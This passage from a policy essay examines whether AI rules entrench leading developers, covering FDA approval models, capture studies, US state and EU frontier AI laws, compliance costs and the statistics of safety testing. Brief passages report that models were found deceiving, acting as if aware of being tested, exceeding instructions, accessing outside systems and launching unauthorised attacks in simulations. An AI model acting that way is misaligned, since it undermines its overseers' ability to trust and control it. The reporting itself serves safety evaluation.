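| Familiar firm | 7 or 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Familiar firm with a worse record | 8 or 10 | 1 | 0 |

The first two drugs have the same expected harm of 8. The regulator approves the familiar firm's drug at once because another trial could not change its decision. It makes the unknown firm wait because a trial might show that its drug is disastrous. It even approves the drug in the bottom row at once, although that drug is more dangerous on average than the unknown firm's. In this example, the regulator delays the unknown firm because it has more to learn about that firm's drug, not because it dislikes risk for its own sake.

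Being early helps for a different reason. Suppose the unknown firm's drug is the first for its disease, and desperate patients raise the cost of delay from 1 to 4. Another trial is now worth only 1, so the regulator approves the drug immediately. Once patients have a treatment, the pressure eases and the cost of delay falls back to 1. A second unknown firm then applies with a better drug, with a benefit of 11. Approving it now is worth 3, but another trial is worth 4.5, so the regulator makes the better drug wait for another trial.

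Larger companies can also survive delays more easily. A few extra months of review might bankrupt a start-up with one product but hardly affect a company with fifty. Firms can also lobby, which Carpenter expects to add to the advantage. But faster approvals for big firms don't by themselves show that those firms captured the agency.

Drug reviews in the United States fit the model fairly well. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. They attributed large firms' faster approvals mainly to the agency's familiarity with firms that had submitted many drugs before and to its preference for the first drugs for a disease. The effect of familiarity grew when firms merged.

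A later study, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010), examined how the order of entry affected the time the FDA took to review drugs. Early drugs might get better treatment because their makers had captured the agency or because patients' demands had shaped its priorities, and the study allowed for both explanations. It found that earlier entrants tended to get faster reviews, and contrasted this pattern with the capture and rent-seeking accounts. The 1962 drug law, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, seems to have increased the early entrants' advantage. A 1992 law that made drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews had no visible effect on it. If company money bought protection from later rivals, the fees might have been expected to make some difference, though the newcomers paid them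 too.

Evidence of this kind makes capture less necessary as an explanation but doesn't rule it out. A newcomer faces the same delay either way, but the cause matters to a legislator because stricter limits on lobbying would not reduce an advantage that comes from regulators' familiarity with established firms. Clear standards of evidence or extra reviewers might do more to keep unknown firms from waiting longer than the uncertainty requires.

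### Studies of capture in AI

Papers on AI disagree about which kind of capture to worry about. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organisations may use rules to enrich themselves unjustly. It describes the injustices that captured safety rules are likely to create and criticises several proposals for preventing them. *Law Proofing the Future* draws on Metcalf for its three reasons why AI is prone to capture. On this argument, the danger comes mainly from having rules that benefit somebody, such as strict rules that keep rivals out. The argument is about what is likely and includes no count of cases.

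Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 had the opposite worry, that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. These experts mentioned attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act, and to raise the Act's computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

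Only three of the experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One said that developers weren't trying to build barriers because they hadn't yet turned their products into a successful business. That was fair in early 2024 but is now out of date. The other said that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This matches Rasmusen and Zupan's argument that firms with very large sunk costs need little protection, but it applies only to rivals that would have to spend a similar amount.

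A former congressional staffer, whose account is closer to Salop and Scheffman's, said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they pay nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. Mattel's laboratories gave the company much the same advantage, whether or not it had asked for the law.

Seventeen interviews can show which concerns informed people have, but not how common each practice is. The interviewers also gave the experts a list of routes of influence to comment on, which probably affected the counts. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think industry had already captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the policy debate continues.

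Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports.

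Forty-nine of the articles also contained an argument that helped to justify the industry's position. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. All 11 recurring arguments the study identified favour less regulation, later regulation or voluntary rules.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 cases they identified no mechanism in common until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture there is or to show whether it changed any law.

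Their definition of capture is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's. Some of the most frequent mechanisms were ignoring existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition or labour, and interpreting those laws in contentious ways. A company that breaks a copyright law may do serious harm, but it hasn't influenced the law.

The 249 instances are better evidence that companies resist regulation than that they don't seek it as protection from rivals. The list of mechanisms has no separate entry for a company that asks for a strict law to burden its rivals, so a reader who came across such a request would probably have recorded it as lobbying.

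## Who carries the burden under frontier AI laws

Sacks's complaint about fixed costs was a prediction about a plan. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already passed laws for developers of the largest AI models, which specify what each company must do and when.

### The thresholds

The three state laws share two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU has two computing thresholds and no revenue threshold.

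| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | None | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

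The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives every frontier developer a few basic duties. The developer must publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must tell the state within 15 days about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

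The expensive duties apply only to large developers, which the law defines by revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise the assessments in its model reports. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, although employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation.

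The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act along the same lines. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file ownership details every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section that creates this charge, does not give an amount or a formula.

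Illinois has a similar charge and similar fines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Only Illinois, of the three states, requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to certify that any model is safe.

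In the EU, most models that can generate language, images or video count as general-purpose once their training exceeds 10²³ operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Their providers must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can argue that its model isn't capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

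*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

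Some EU duties apply regardless of computing or revenue. For example, anyone who provides a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depend on the system's purpose.

Earlier US bills used spending to determine which developers they covered. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered new models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group to design an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original RAISE Act covered developers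 that had spent over $100 million in total on computing, including over $5 million on one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Both states ended up with a revenue threshold, which spares laboratories that have spent heavily but sold little. Such a threshold would be a strange choice for incumbents trying to keep out new laboratories.

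### Three developers

Three hypothetical companies sell in all three states and the EU. The incumbent has $20 billion in yearly revenue and several models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations each. The challenger has raised $2 billion, sells $30 million a year and has just trained its first model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The small firm has $3 million in revenue. It takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²² to adapt it to write letters for banks.

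| Duty | Incumbent | Challenger | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model reports and incident reports (three states) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety framework and risk summaries (three states) | Yes | Once revenue passes $500 million | No |
| Share of the regulator's costs (New York, Illinois) | Yes | Once revenue passes $500 million | No |
| Yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Yes | Once revenue passes $500 million | No |
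| Fines under the state laws | Yes | Once revenue passes $500 million | No |
| General-purpose and systemic-risk duties (EU) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marking of AI-generated output (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the three states, the incumbent carries nearly all of the burden. Suppose the challenger's revenue passes $500 million in October 2028. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, the challenger becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, which gives it about three months' warning. It needs a published framework at once, but the Illinois audit duty doesn't start until 1 April.

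A large developer isn't always an incumbent. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales would count as a large developer from its first frontier model, and so would a new laboratory that a large company controls, because affiliates' revenue counts.

The state laws impose the largest burden, relative to revenue, on a company that has just grown large enough for the full set of duties to apply. If those duties cost $10 million a year, they take 2 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million and 0.05 percent from an incumbent with $20 billion. The incumbent may also have less to change. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, which matches what the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about laws that require what large companies already do. But those frameworks are public, so the smaller company can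 copy much of the work.

EU law is harder on the challenger, which must meet the same obligations as the incumbent before it has earned much. The challenger's maximum fine of €15 million is more than half its yearly revenue, while the incumbent's maximum is 3 percent of its yearly revenue. The challenger could postpone its European launch, but it would lose those customers.

The small firm would take on the EU's duties for general-purpose models only if its changes used more than a third of the original model's computing. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, a thousand times what the firm used. Even then, the firm would have to document only its own changes. The threshold is much easier to reach with a small base model, since a third of 10²³ operations costs only about $50,000 in rented computing.

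The firm's position in Illinois would be less clear if it adapted a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York count the computing that the developer itself "has used". The Illinois definition omits those words and counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. Read literally, it could mean that anyone who fine-tunes such a model has trained a frontier model. The legislature probably didn't intend that, and even under that reading the firm would owe only the basic duties and wouldn't face the law's fines.

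### The cost of compliance and the cost of a training run

These laws leave developers a lot of choice about how much testing to do, so their cost is hard to estimate. The best-known published estimates are for a different set of rules, the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, then warned that one high-risk system could cost a small business up to €400,000. The study's researchers objected that the think tank had applied worst-case figures too widely.

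A frontier training run costs far more. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. This roughly agrees with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations, cost $40 million in chips and energy.

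Even the disputed €400,000 is less than half a percent of the run's $140 million cost. A frontier developer would pay more than that, because it needs specialists to test for dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. But $10 million, more than twenty times the disputed figure, would still be only about 7 percent of the cost of the run.

A cost of that size can deter only a project that was barely worth starting. Suppose a $140 million model has a 25 percent chance of earning $700 million and otherwise earns nothing. The expected revenue is $175 million and the expected profit is $35 million, so another $10 million in costs doesn't deter investors. If the chance of success is 21 percent, the expected profit is $7 million, and the same added cost deters them by turning it into an expected loss.

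Under the states' revenue threshold, a developer pays most of the compliance cost only if its model sells. If that cost is $10 million and the model has a 21 percent chance of success, the expected cost is $2.1 million, and the project goes ahead. In the earlier example of a uniform rule, a start-up had to pay for compliance before it knew whether anyone would buy its product. The state laws mostly avoid that problem, but the EU's laws do not.

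An entrant that can afford the training run can nearly always afford to comply with these laws. None of the four laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. The states accept a report published on the day of release, and the EU asks for a notification rather than an application. A required wait could deter entrants more than the expense of complying. If a model earns money for ten months before something better replaces it, a one-month delay could cost a tenth of its revenue, or $70 million for a model that would have earned $700 million.

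### How the burden could spread

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date as more models cross them. Only a few models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If computing gets 30 percent cheaper every year, the $140 million run will cost about $34 million in four years, and a $10 million compliance bill will equal about 30 percent of that. The revenue threshold would still protect small developers in the three states, but they would have no similar protection in the EU.

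A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models. Newsom argued in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. If legislators responded by lowering the threshold, smaller companies would bear the burden. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when changes in technology make it necessary. Either could also propose a higher threshold, which would help entrants.

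Customers may pass duties down to suppliers the law doesn't cover. A bank might send a small firm the same safety questionnaire it sends the incumbent, to avoid keeping two versions. In Illinois, auditors must also examine how a large developer's contractors carry out its controls, so a five-person company that sells test data to the incumbent could have to answer questions from the incumbent's auditor.

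Customers' legal worries can favor large vendors. After the European privacy law took effect, websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones. But that law exposed the websites themselves to fines, whereas the three state laws impose no duties on a bank that only buys an AI product, so the bank has less reason to avoid small vendors. In Illinois, the direct obligations fall on a small set of developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

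Legislatures can remove exemptions, too. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to allow time for growth in what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors". California dropped the audit requirement, and Illinois then adopted one with an earlier start date.

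An investor should therefore account for the risk of losing an exemption. If the challenger has a one-in-five chance of soon facing the full $10 million a year, its expected costs rise by $2 million a year, which is a small sum for a laboratory with $2 billion. The small firm's exemption is worth much more to it than the challenger's is to the challenger, because even a $500,000 bill would take a sixth of the small firm's revenue.

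### What an exemption for existing models is worth

The state laws give existing models a slight advantage. California requires a model report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so models released before 2026 never needed one. A large developer's safety framework must still cover those models, so the exemption saves little more than the work of writing a web page.

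Under Article 111 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models had to comply immediately, although the Commission could not impose fines in the rules' first year.

If compliance costs €3 million a year per model, an exempt model that stays on sale for nine months after the cut-off saves its owner €2.25 million, and one that stays on sale for the full two years saves €6 million. Unlike the exempt plants in the earlier example, an exempt model probably earns its owner no rent, because several companies had exempt models and could easily serve more customers.

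Exempting older models saves providers less compliance work than it seems to, because much of that work applies to the whole company. A provider that launches one new model needs a copyright policy and staff to deal with the AI Office, even if its older models are exempt. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, and made it the default in ChatGPT.

An exemption is more useful if it also covers later versions of a model. Shortly before the EU's rules took effect, the law firm Simmons & Simmons asked the Commission, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), to exempt every later version of an exempt model, whoever made it. The firm thought it would be farcical if a small adjustment brought duties that the original model did not have. It also worried that small companies would have to explain changes to a model that its maker had not yet documented.

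According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines, published later that month, treat an original developer's later work as part of the same model's life, however much computing it uses. The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and went on sale in July 2025. If its developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training in 2026, the model still counts as the same one and, on this reading, the developer can wait until August 2027 to comply. An outsider that adds the same amount has presumably made a new model and must meet the obligations for its changes immediately.

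That is an advantage for the incumbent, and it comes more from the definition of a model than from the exemption. It also gives the developer a reason to keep improving an old model instead of training a new one. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the exemption ends in August 2027, when a developer that relied on it would be selling a model built on a training run at least two years old.

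The EU's exemption for high-risk systems has no such date. The rules will apply to most systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that already sells software for screening job applicants could stay exempt as long as it avoids significant design changes, while a new competitor must comply from the start. The exemption gives the existing company a reason not to modernise, as the owners of old power plants have.

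Internal use could make an exemption far more valuable, because a developer can use one model to help build the next. The EU's rules cover internal use if it is essential to providing a product or service to others. California doesn't require a report on a model that a developer uses only internally, though large developers must still send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

Suppose a future law required a six-month review before a developer could use a new model internally, but exempted models already in use. If an incumbent's exempt model made its research 20 percent faster, the incumbent would do 7.2 months' worth of work while a challenger waiting for review did six, giving the incumbent a lead of 1.2 months. If the law also counted each successor to an exempt model as the same model, the incumbent would never have to wait, and its lead would reach six months after five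 such reviews.

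## Whether a strict limit on catastrophic risk favours leading AI developers

None of the four laws sets a numerical limit on the risk a developer may take. If one did, a developer would have to prove its model was under the limit, and a stricter limit would require much more proof.

### The cost of proof

Suppose a model fails at a certain rate, p, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

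(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost at $20 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | $6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | $600 million |

The $20 is an assumed cost, which might cover running an AI agent through a long task and having someone check what it did. Every tenfold tightening of the limit multiplies the bill by ten, and the last figure is more than four times the cost of the $140 million training run in the earlier example. The bill doesn't depend on the developer's size, so $6 million is 20 percent of yearly revenue for the challenger with $30 million in sales and 0.03 percent for the incumbent with $20 billion.

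A safe model can also fail the test through bad luck. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the true rate is one in 10,000, the model has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials. A rich company can afford to plan for the longer test, or to start again.

Showing that a model meets a loose limit takes few trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has more than the 299 trials needed for a limit of one in 100. Any entrant can download it. But if nobody can run more than 10,000 trials, even a test with no failures cannot establish a rate below about one in 3,300, whoever pays for it.

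Engineers use a method called subset simulation to estimate the rates of some rare failures with fewer trials than direct sampling. It divides the path to a failure into steps, each of which happens in about a tenth of the cases that got through the step before. According to *SCARCE* (2026), direct sampling takes about 100/p trials to estimate a small failure rate p, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million. With 1,000 trials per step, subset simulation takes about 6,000. The method needs a measure of how close each trial came to failing, and a conversation with a chatbot has no obvious one. *SCARCE* tries to derive the measure from embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. If regulators came to trust such methods, tightening the limit would add far less to the testing needed to show compliance, and the argument that strict limits entrench leading developers would be much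 weaker.

### Evidence about events that nobody can rehearse

Testers can't run trials until a catastrophe happens, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen or will attack a simulated computer network. However many trials they run, they still have to use judgement to estimate how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

Even the stand-ins have to resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the usual condition that each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in real operation. That is hard to arrange when people are trying to misuse the product and change their methods as they learn what works. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes a report by the UK government's AI Security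 Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation.

Other failures are of kinds nobody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about the inputs, no number of tests fixed in advance can put a useful upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. The paper instead proposes testing until the results indicate that new kinds have become rare enough.

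Testing safeguards separately can save a developer money if the safeguards fail independently, but it may save nothing if one clever attack could defeat them all. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and each gets through 300 trials without a failure. Each failure rate is then below about one in 100. If the safeguards fail independently, multiplying the three rates puts the combined rate below about one in a million, from only 900 trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume independence. Under that bound, the same 900 trials show only that the combined rate is below about one in 300, which 900 tests of the whole system without a failure would also have shown.

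For a similar reason, published results can look stronger than they are. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one of Anthropic's counted tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times each. Neither can be treated as a count of independent trials.

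Developers and researchers have therefore turned to safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case might argue that a model lacks the skill to cause a disaster, or that safeguards would prevent one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the layers of protection the company relies on in the meantime: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

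Most of the cost of a safety case is skilled staff time, so the cost doesn't follow the 3/p rule. But someone has to decide whether the safety case's argument is good enough, and a stricter limit leaves more to that person's judgement because trials can provide less of the evidence needed.

### How strictness could entrench the leaders

A company that writes a safety case for one model can reuse much of it for the next. A leader that releases five models a year therefore pays less per model than an entrant with only one. The leader also already employs people who know how to run the tests.

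The leading developer may also have an operating record. If its current model does 300,000 tasks a day under close monitoring, one day without a detected failure provides as many trials as the table requires for a limit of one in 100,000. Those trials come from real use, while an entrant has to pay for trials and guess how customers will use its model. However, the record covers only the current model, and a new model different enough to be worth releasing may fail in different ways. Any failure that the monitors miss is also recorded as a success.

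Vague criteria help companies that know the regulator, even if those companies never lobby. Suppose a law requires models to be "acceptably safe", and officials might accept any one of three test programmes, each costing $6 million. A leader whose staff meet the officials every week finds out which programme they prefer and pays $6 million. A newcomer that can't find out pays $18 million for all three. The newcomer may also wait longer for a decision if the regulator needs to learn more about unfamiliar firms, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval.

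### How strictness could restrain them

Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, so leading developers usually reach a limit first. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. An unreleased model had also gained access to outside systems during internal tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. A developer whose models were far below that threshold had no such reason to pause.

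A developer with a weaker model can also make a safety case more easily, because it can show that the model can't do the dangerous thing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The template starts with cheap preliminary tests and has separate measures for models that reach the frontier.

By the time followers reach the limit, the leader may have already done much of the work needed to comply with it. For example, the leader might have spent $50 million inventing tests, developing safeguards and finding out what the regulator will accept, while a follower that copies the published parts spends $10 million. But followers can't copy safeguards that the leader keeps secret. Published test questions can also end up in other models' training data, which makes a good score on them weak evidence.

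### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

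GPT-6.1 Astra was also expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful but can also lead it to exceed its instructions, so the case fits the idea that risk rises with capability.

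The decision also shows that a safety limit can hurt a leading developer. Jackson notes that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He thinks the trailing companies have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their own models. OpenAI's loss may have been fairly small, however. The company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

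But the case can't show what a legal limit would do. OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and made the decision, and it was the only company delayed. A law would have applied the same bar to Anthropic and Google, and perhaps to companies with much less testing experience. The bar also concerned deception and obedience rather than the probability of catastrophe. And we can't conclude from one model that weaker models would have passed, because a weaker model could be just as deceptive.

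The decision also left GPT-6 Astra on sale. According to Jackson, the AI Security Institute had just reported that this model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. A law that blocked only new releases would likewise have let OpenAI keep selling Astra while it repaired the newer model, but a start-up whose first model failed would have had nothing to sell.

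### When each effect is larger

The effect of a limit on a leader's position depends on how long each company takes to prove that its model is safe:

new lead = old lead + follower's proving time − leader's proving time

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs four months to prove that its model meets the limit.

| Situation | Follower's proving time | Leader's new lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader observes the limit | 0 months | 2 months |
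| The follower can reuse the leader's tests and safeguards | 1 month | 3 months |
| Each company has to develop its own | 4 months | 6 months |
| The follower also lacks staff, records and access to the regulator | 10 months | 12 months |

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the top row, with OpenAI as the leader. A strict limit restrains leaders if followers can prove safety faster than the leader did, and entrenches them if followers take longer. Tightening the limit lengthens both proving times, so it magnifies any existing difference between them but doesn't by itself favour either outcome. If doubling the required evidence doubles both times, the lead in the second row falls to zero and the lead in the bottom row grows to 18 months.

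The effect of a strict limit depends on companies' money as well as their time. A follower that runs out of cash in month seven never finishes a ten-month proof that it meets the limit, and the leader then keeps its position until another company tries.

If no developer can prove that a more capable model meets the risk limit, the limit acts as a cap on capability. The leader has to stop at the cap, and its competitors catch up. The companies then compete on price, which hurts a leader that used to charge more for a better model. A cap can still protect the leader if it exempts a model that is already above it, or if it covers only models for sale and the leader keeps improving its models for internal use.

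The burden also depends on how the limit is worded. A limit on failures per task requires the same number of trials from every developer, while a limit on each developer's total failures requires more trials from those whose models do more tasks. Suppose the law allows each developer one serious failure a year. A developer whose model does 1 million tasks a year then needs a failure rate of at most one in a million, which takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show. A developer whose model does 1 billion tasks a year needs about 3 billion. The public might reasonably prefer a limit on total failures, since it cares about the number of disasters rather than the rate per task. But if each developer is allowed one failure, a hundred small developers could still cause a hundred failures a year between them.

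A strict limit is most likely to entrench leading developers if it requires expensive, private evidence, has vague criteria, and applies to weak models as well as strong ones. A limit that applies only above a certain level of capability and uses public, settled tests is most likely to restrain them. Legislators can control most of these conditions without changing how strict the limit is.

### "Certified Safe" and the burden on entrants

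*Certified Safe* (2024) designs an approval system for frontier AI, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company would need permission to train any model above a high computing threshold. During training, the company and the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The company could release the model only after it passed.

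*Certified Safe* classes "undue burdens for small and entering firms" as a "shallow challenge", meaning one of the obstacles to this scheme that look easiest to overcome. It accepts that large companies might lobby against smaller ones, that firms with many products tend to get faster approval and need less evidence, and that a small company might not be able to afford the process. But it expects few small companies to be above the threshold. It proposes helping entrants through subsidies, possibly funded by industry fees, and closer involvement by the regulator.

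It uses "deep" only for problems it considers much harder, such as writing a complete list of requirements, creating reliable experiments, deciding which models to cover and keeping delays short. This division is a problem because the burden on entrants depends on the deep problems. A subsidy can pay for an agreed experiment, but it doesn't help a newcomer find out what the regulator will accept. And if companies write the requirements with the regulator, one that has done so five times will probably do it better than a newcomer.

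The expectation that few small companies will apply also depends on where the threshold is set. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with capabilities at the threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Such a model would use far less computing, so the regulator would have to lower the threshold to cover it. The rules would then apply to companies that might find even a subsidised approval process a serious burden.

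One of its predictions suggests that strict approval could instead help followers: the process will become cheaper as the regulator and companies build up tests, guidance and safety measures. The median FDA review of a new drug took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. If AI approval followed the same course, the first companies through, mostly the leaders, would face the longest delays. However, the study of drug reviews described earlier found that early entrants within a disease tended to get faster reviews than later ones. Both can be true, because reviews can get faster over time while the second drug for a disease still waits longer than the first.

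### Public testing and shared evidence

A government could remove much of the fixed cost by testing models itself. At $6 million each, testing 30 models a year would cost $180 million. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would take $20 million from the incumbent in the earlier example and $30,000 from the challenger, so fees from nine companies of the incumbent's size would cover the programme. In a passage quoted in *Certified Safe*, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that governments could subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. Contributors to the 2023 paper included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the idea isn't confined to critics of the leading companies.

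Public testing has an advantage over a subsidy because a public laboratory can keep its questions secret from every developer. Nobody can then train a model on them, and the leading developers don't assess their own models. The laboratory also learns about an unknown company's model directly, which should give the regulator less reason to trust familiar companies over new ones. The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra shows that a public body can already find problems in a leading model, though that test didn't decide whether OpenAI could sell it.

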